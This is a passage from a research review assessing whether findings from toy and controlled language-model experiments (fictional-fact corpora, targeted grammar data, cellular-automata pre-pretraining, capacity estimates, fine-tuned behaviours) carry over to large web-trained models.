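Researchers can also keep most of the training text natural and control only a small part of it. In 2024, Chang and colleagues added invented facts to ordinary pretraining data for OLMo-7B, so they knew exactly when each fact appeared in training. But nobody could list what the model had already learned about similar subjects from the natural text.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) point out another limitation of Chang and colleagues' passages, many of which described futuristic scenes such as interstellar travel. They wanted their own dataset to describe invented but ordinary events. GPT-4o wrote a short premise for each event, expanded it into a structured list of people, places and other details, and then turned the list into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. It also wrote questions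 about the documents. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers used only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues then continued training pretrained Llama and Gemma models on a mix of 5 percent fiction and 95 percent web text. They had also tried 50 and 100 percent fiction, but at those levels the models appeared to memorise the documents word for word, with no visible period of generalisation. The amount of other text can therefore change the kind of learning that occurs, at least in a pretrained model. A corpus containing only invented documents may exaggerate verbatim memorisation.

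Accuracy on the questions improved least when the models trained on the structured lists, and more when they trained on the varied documents. This agrees with the bioS finding that varied text makes facts easier to use, but the comparison did not control for repetition. Fiction always made up 5 percent of the text, so training repeated the lists, a smaller dataset, more often than the documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also warn that the models may have learned what the fictional documents are generally like rather than the particular facts in them.

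*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* trained GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text. The model trained on unmodified web text scored below chance (50 percent) on nine of the 67 grammatical patterns in the BLiMP test. For each of these nine patterns, the researchers trained a new model after replacing 1 percent of the web text with generated passages containing about 3,000 examples of the pattern.

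Accuracy rose on eight of the nine patterns. On a rule about where "ever" can appear in a sentence with "only", accuracy rose from 20.9 to 69.4 percent. On a rule about words such as "himself", replacing 0.01 percent of the corpus with generated text raised accuracy from 37.2 to 72.3 percent. That share contained about 30 examples, and the model saw each one 20 times. More examples did not always help, since accuracy on the "only" rule was 41.9 percent with 0.01 percent generated text and 31.0 percent with 0.1 percent.

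The researchers also trained a control model with 1 percent generated text that did not target any pattern. Its scores on the nine patterns ranged from 10.8 points below the ordinary model's to 7.5 points above. The smallest of the eight improvements was 11.8 points, so chance or the style of the generated text may have contributed to it. The largest improvements are far outside the control model's range.

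With 1 percent of targeted text, the small model reached 78.9 percent on the "himself" rule, while Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 49.6 percent after training on over 15 trillion tokens. Llama 3 probably didn't see too few examples in absolute terms, since its training text almost certainly contains many more than 30. The pattern may have been too small a share of the text, or other constructions may have taught the model something that conflicts with it. The experiment shows that a small model can learn the rule from few examples, but it doesn't explain why Llama 3 failed to learn it.

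### A benefit that shrinks with more language

Work on pre-pretraining is a reason for caution about assuming that effects persist at larger scale. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on artificial sequences before any natural language, in the hope that it learns general skills such as tracking rules over long stretches of text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences that show how a 12 by 12 grid of cells changes over time. Each cell has ten possible states, and a small neural network with random parameters determines how the cells change. Every sequence has its own network, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones.

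Models learned language better after training on 164 million tokens of such sequences, but the gain did not consistently grow with scale. On a corpus of educational web pages, perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by 4 percent in a model with 1.6 billion parameters and by 6 percent in one with 3 billion, which trained on proportionally more text. On another web corpus, the gain was 8.6 percent for the best model with 400 million parameters and 5.8 percent for the one with 3 billion.

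Stern and colleagues reproduced one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and obtained a gain of 5.4 percent. They then changed only the scale of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0 percent, and training with and without pre-pretraining then gave indistinguishable results. The original comparison had therefore used an unnecessarily weak baseline. Pre-pretraining might still have had some benefit at the new scale, because Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best number of artificial tokens.

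Next, they varied the amount of natural language available to a 336-million-parameter model, using the best starting values for each method. With 50 or 100 million tokens of language, pre-pretraining on either cellular automata or sequences of nested brackets still helped. At a billion tokens, the difference was no larger than the variation between random seeds, though a gain remained when the starting values were less suitable.

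In these tests, models trained on the artificial sequences in addition to the natural text, which took extra computation. When Stern and colleagues kept total computation fixed, pre-pretraining never achieved a lower loss on natural language than training only on natural text. This was true even when they had only 100 million tokens of natural text and had to repeat it, and also for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

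They also found that models quickly lost their skill on the artificial sequences once training switched to language. Spreading the sequences throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' language.

The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is not fully settled. Their most surprising result was that cellular automata worked better than an equal amount of natural text in the early stage. Stern and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. They found that resetting the optimiser between two stretches of natural text makes the final loss worse, so such a reset may have worsened the result of the natural-text control.

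Toy effects need not fade with scale. Minder and colleagues found that starting the persona comments early made much more difference in their larger experiment than in their smaller one. In Lu and Zhang's largest toy models, 4-bit training needed 1.05 times as many exposures to reach equal loss at 0.67 training tokens per parameter, and 1.22 times as many at 2.3. The number of people in the corpus also rose, so the cause of the increase is unclear. An experiment at a single scale cannot show whether an effect will grow or disappear at larger scales.

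### Whether capacity estimates carry over

The SYNTH paper concludes much more confidently that predictions about capacity from controlled experiments "transfer cleanly to deployable generalist models". If so, a developer could use Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of about 2 bits per parameter to estimate how large a model has to be to store a given body of knowledge.

The evidence they cite concerns factual accuracy. They asked their models about 500 subjects whose Wikipedia articles had supplied material for the corpus. Another model then split the answers into single facts and compared them with the articles. Of the facts that an article confirmed or contradicted, 42.9 percent were correct for the model with 56 million parameters, 65.1 percent for the 321-million-parameter model and 79.3 percent for the 594-million-parameter model.

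A capacity limit would produce such a rise, but so would almost any other advantage of larger models. A fourth model, which has 13.2 billion parameters and uses about a billion of them for each token, scored only 81.7 percent, which fits a simple capacity account less well. But it trained on less than a third as many tokens as the 594-million-parameter model, so it may not have had enough exposures to fill its capacity. The comparison is too uncontrolled to count for or against the 2-bit estimate.

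The developers also tested the largest model on 600 subjects whose articles were not in the corpus. It declined to answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for subjects in the corpus, and its accuracy when it did answer fell from 82 to 62 percent. A web-trained model with about as many active parameters declined 7 percent of the time and remained 81 percent accurate. This is good evidence that the choice of articles determines what a SYNTH model knows. The test does not measure how much the model can store, and the tendency to decline is partly trained, because a fifth of the generated questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer.

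The study does not estimate bits per parameter or compare predicted capacity with measured capacity. A proper test would estimate how many bits of facts the articles contain, predict the smallest model that could hold them all, and train models smaller and larger than that. Even a successful test would support only part of the inference, because SYNTH contains no web text to compete with its facts.

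### Toy behaviours in pretrained models

In their paper on lessons shared by alignment research and toy models, de la Fuente and Conmy use simple behaviours fine-tuned into pretrained Qwen models as their toy models. Their results therefore provide little evidence about toy corpora and training from scratch, though they are still relevant to the question of mechanism.

In the simplest example, a model was trained on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked questions on other subjects. It boxed its answers 10.3 percent of the time. When every training solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answers, the rate rose to 94.5 percent. The experiment imitates a finding from alignment training, where teaching the reasons for a behaviour helped the behaviour generalise.

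The model still boxed 62.5 percent of its answers when the opening sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, so learning the stated policy may not fully explain the toy effect. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this result. Because an unrelated sentence could produce more than half of the toy effect, the resemblance between the toy and alignment results does not establish a shared mechanism. Some of the success of alignment training with reasons might also come from something other than the reasons.

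Their findings about text written by another model did extend to a larger model. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on responses written by Claude, its GPQA score fell. Mixing in general answers that Qwen had written itself restored most of the score and kept the intended behaviour, while answers to the same prompts from another Claude model did not restore it. The results point in the same direction for a small and a large pretrained model, but they do not cover models trained from scratch.

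### What a toy result can establish by itself

Defenders of toy experiments can accept most of these objections, because their best arguments do not depend on all three premises. A toy experiment can refute a general claim with one counterexample, or show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect.

The bioS models trained on fixed biographies are a counterexample to the claim that a model that can complete a fact can always answer questions about it. Gu and colleagues' small model is a counterexample to the claim that a model with spare capacity learns every fact it sees thousands of times. Someone could restrict either claim to large models trained on the web, but they would then need to explain why size or web text should make it true.

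To show that certain data is enough to produce a result, researchers need to know everything in the corpus. They know this for a toy corpus because they wrote its generator, so they can rule out an overlooked document as the cause. This is why Krasheninnikov and colleagues' smallest model is useful evidence that a model can learn which tags to trust from the toy data alone.

Such a result makes the mechanism a serious candidate wherever the same conditions occur. It does not show that a particular web-trained model uses that mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same outcome. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy, for instance, predicted Pythia's behaviour but probably not its mechanism. Researchers need to look inside the larger model, or change it, before concluding that the cause is the same.

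Toy experiments are much less reliable as evidence that something is impossible. A failure may depend on a feature of the toy setup that nobody considered important, as happened with reverse search. A toy model that fails at a task refutes the claim that language models always succeed at it, but cannot support the claim that they always fail.
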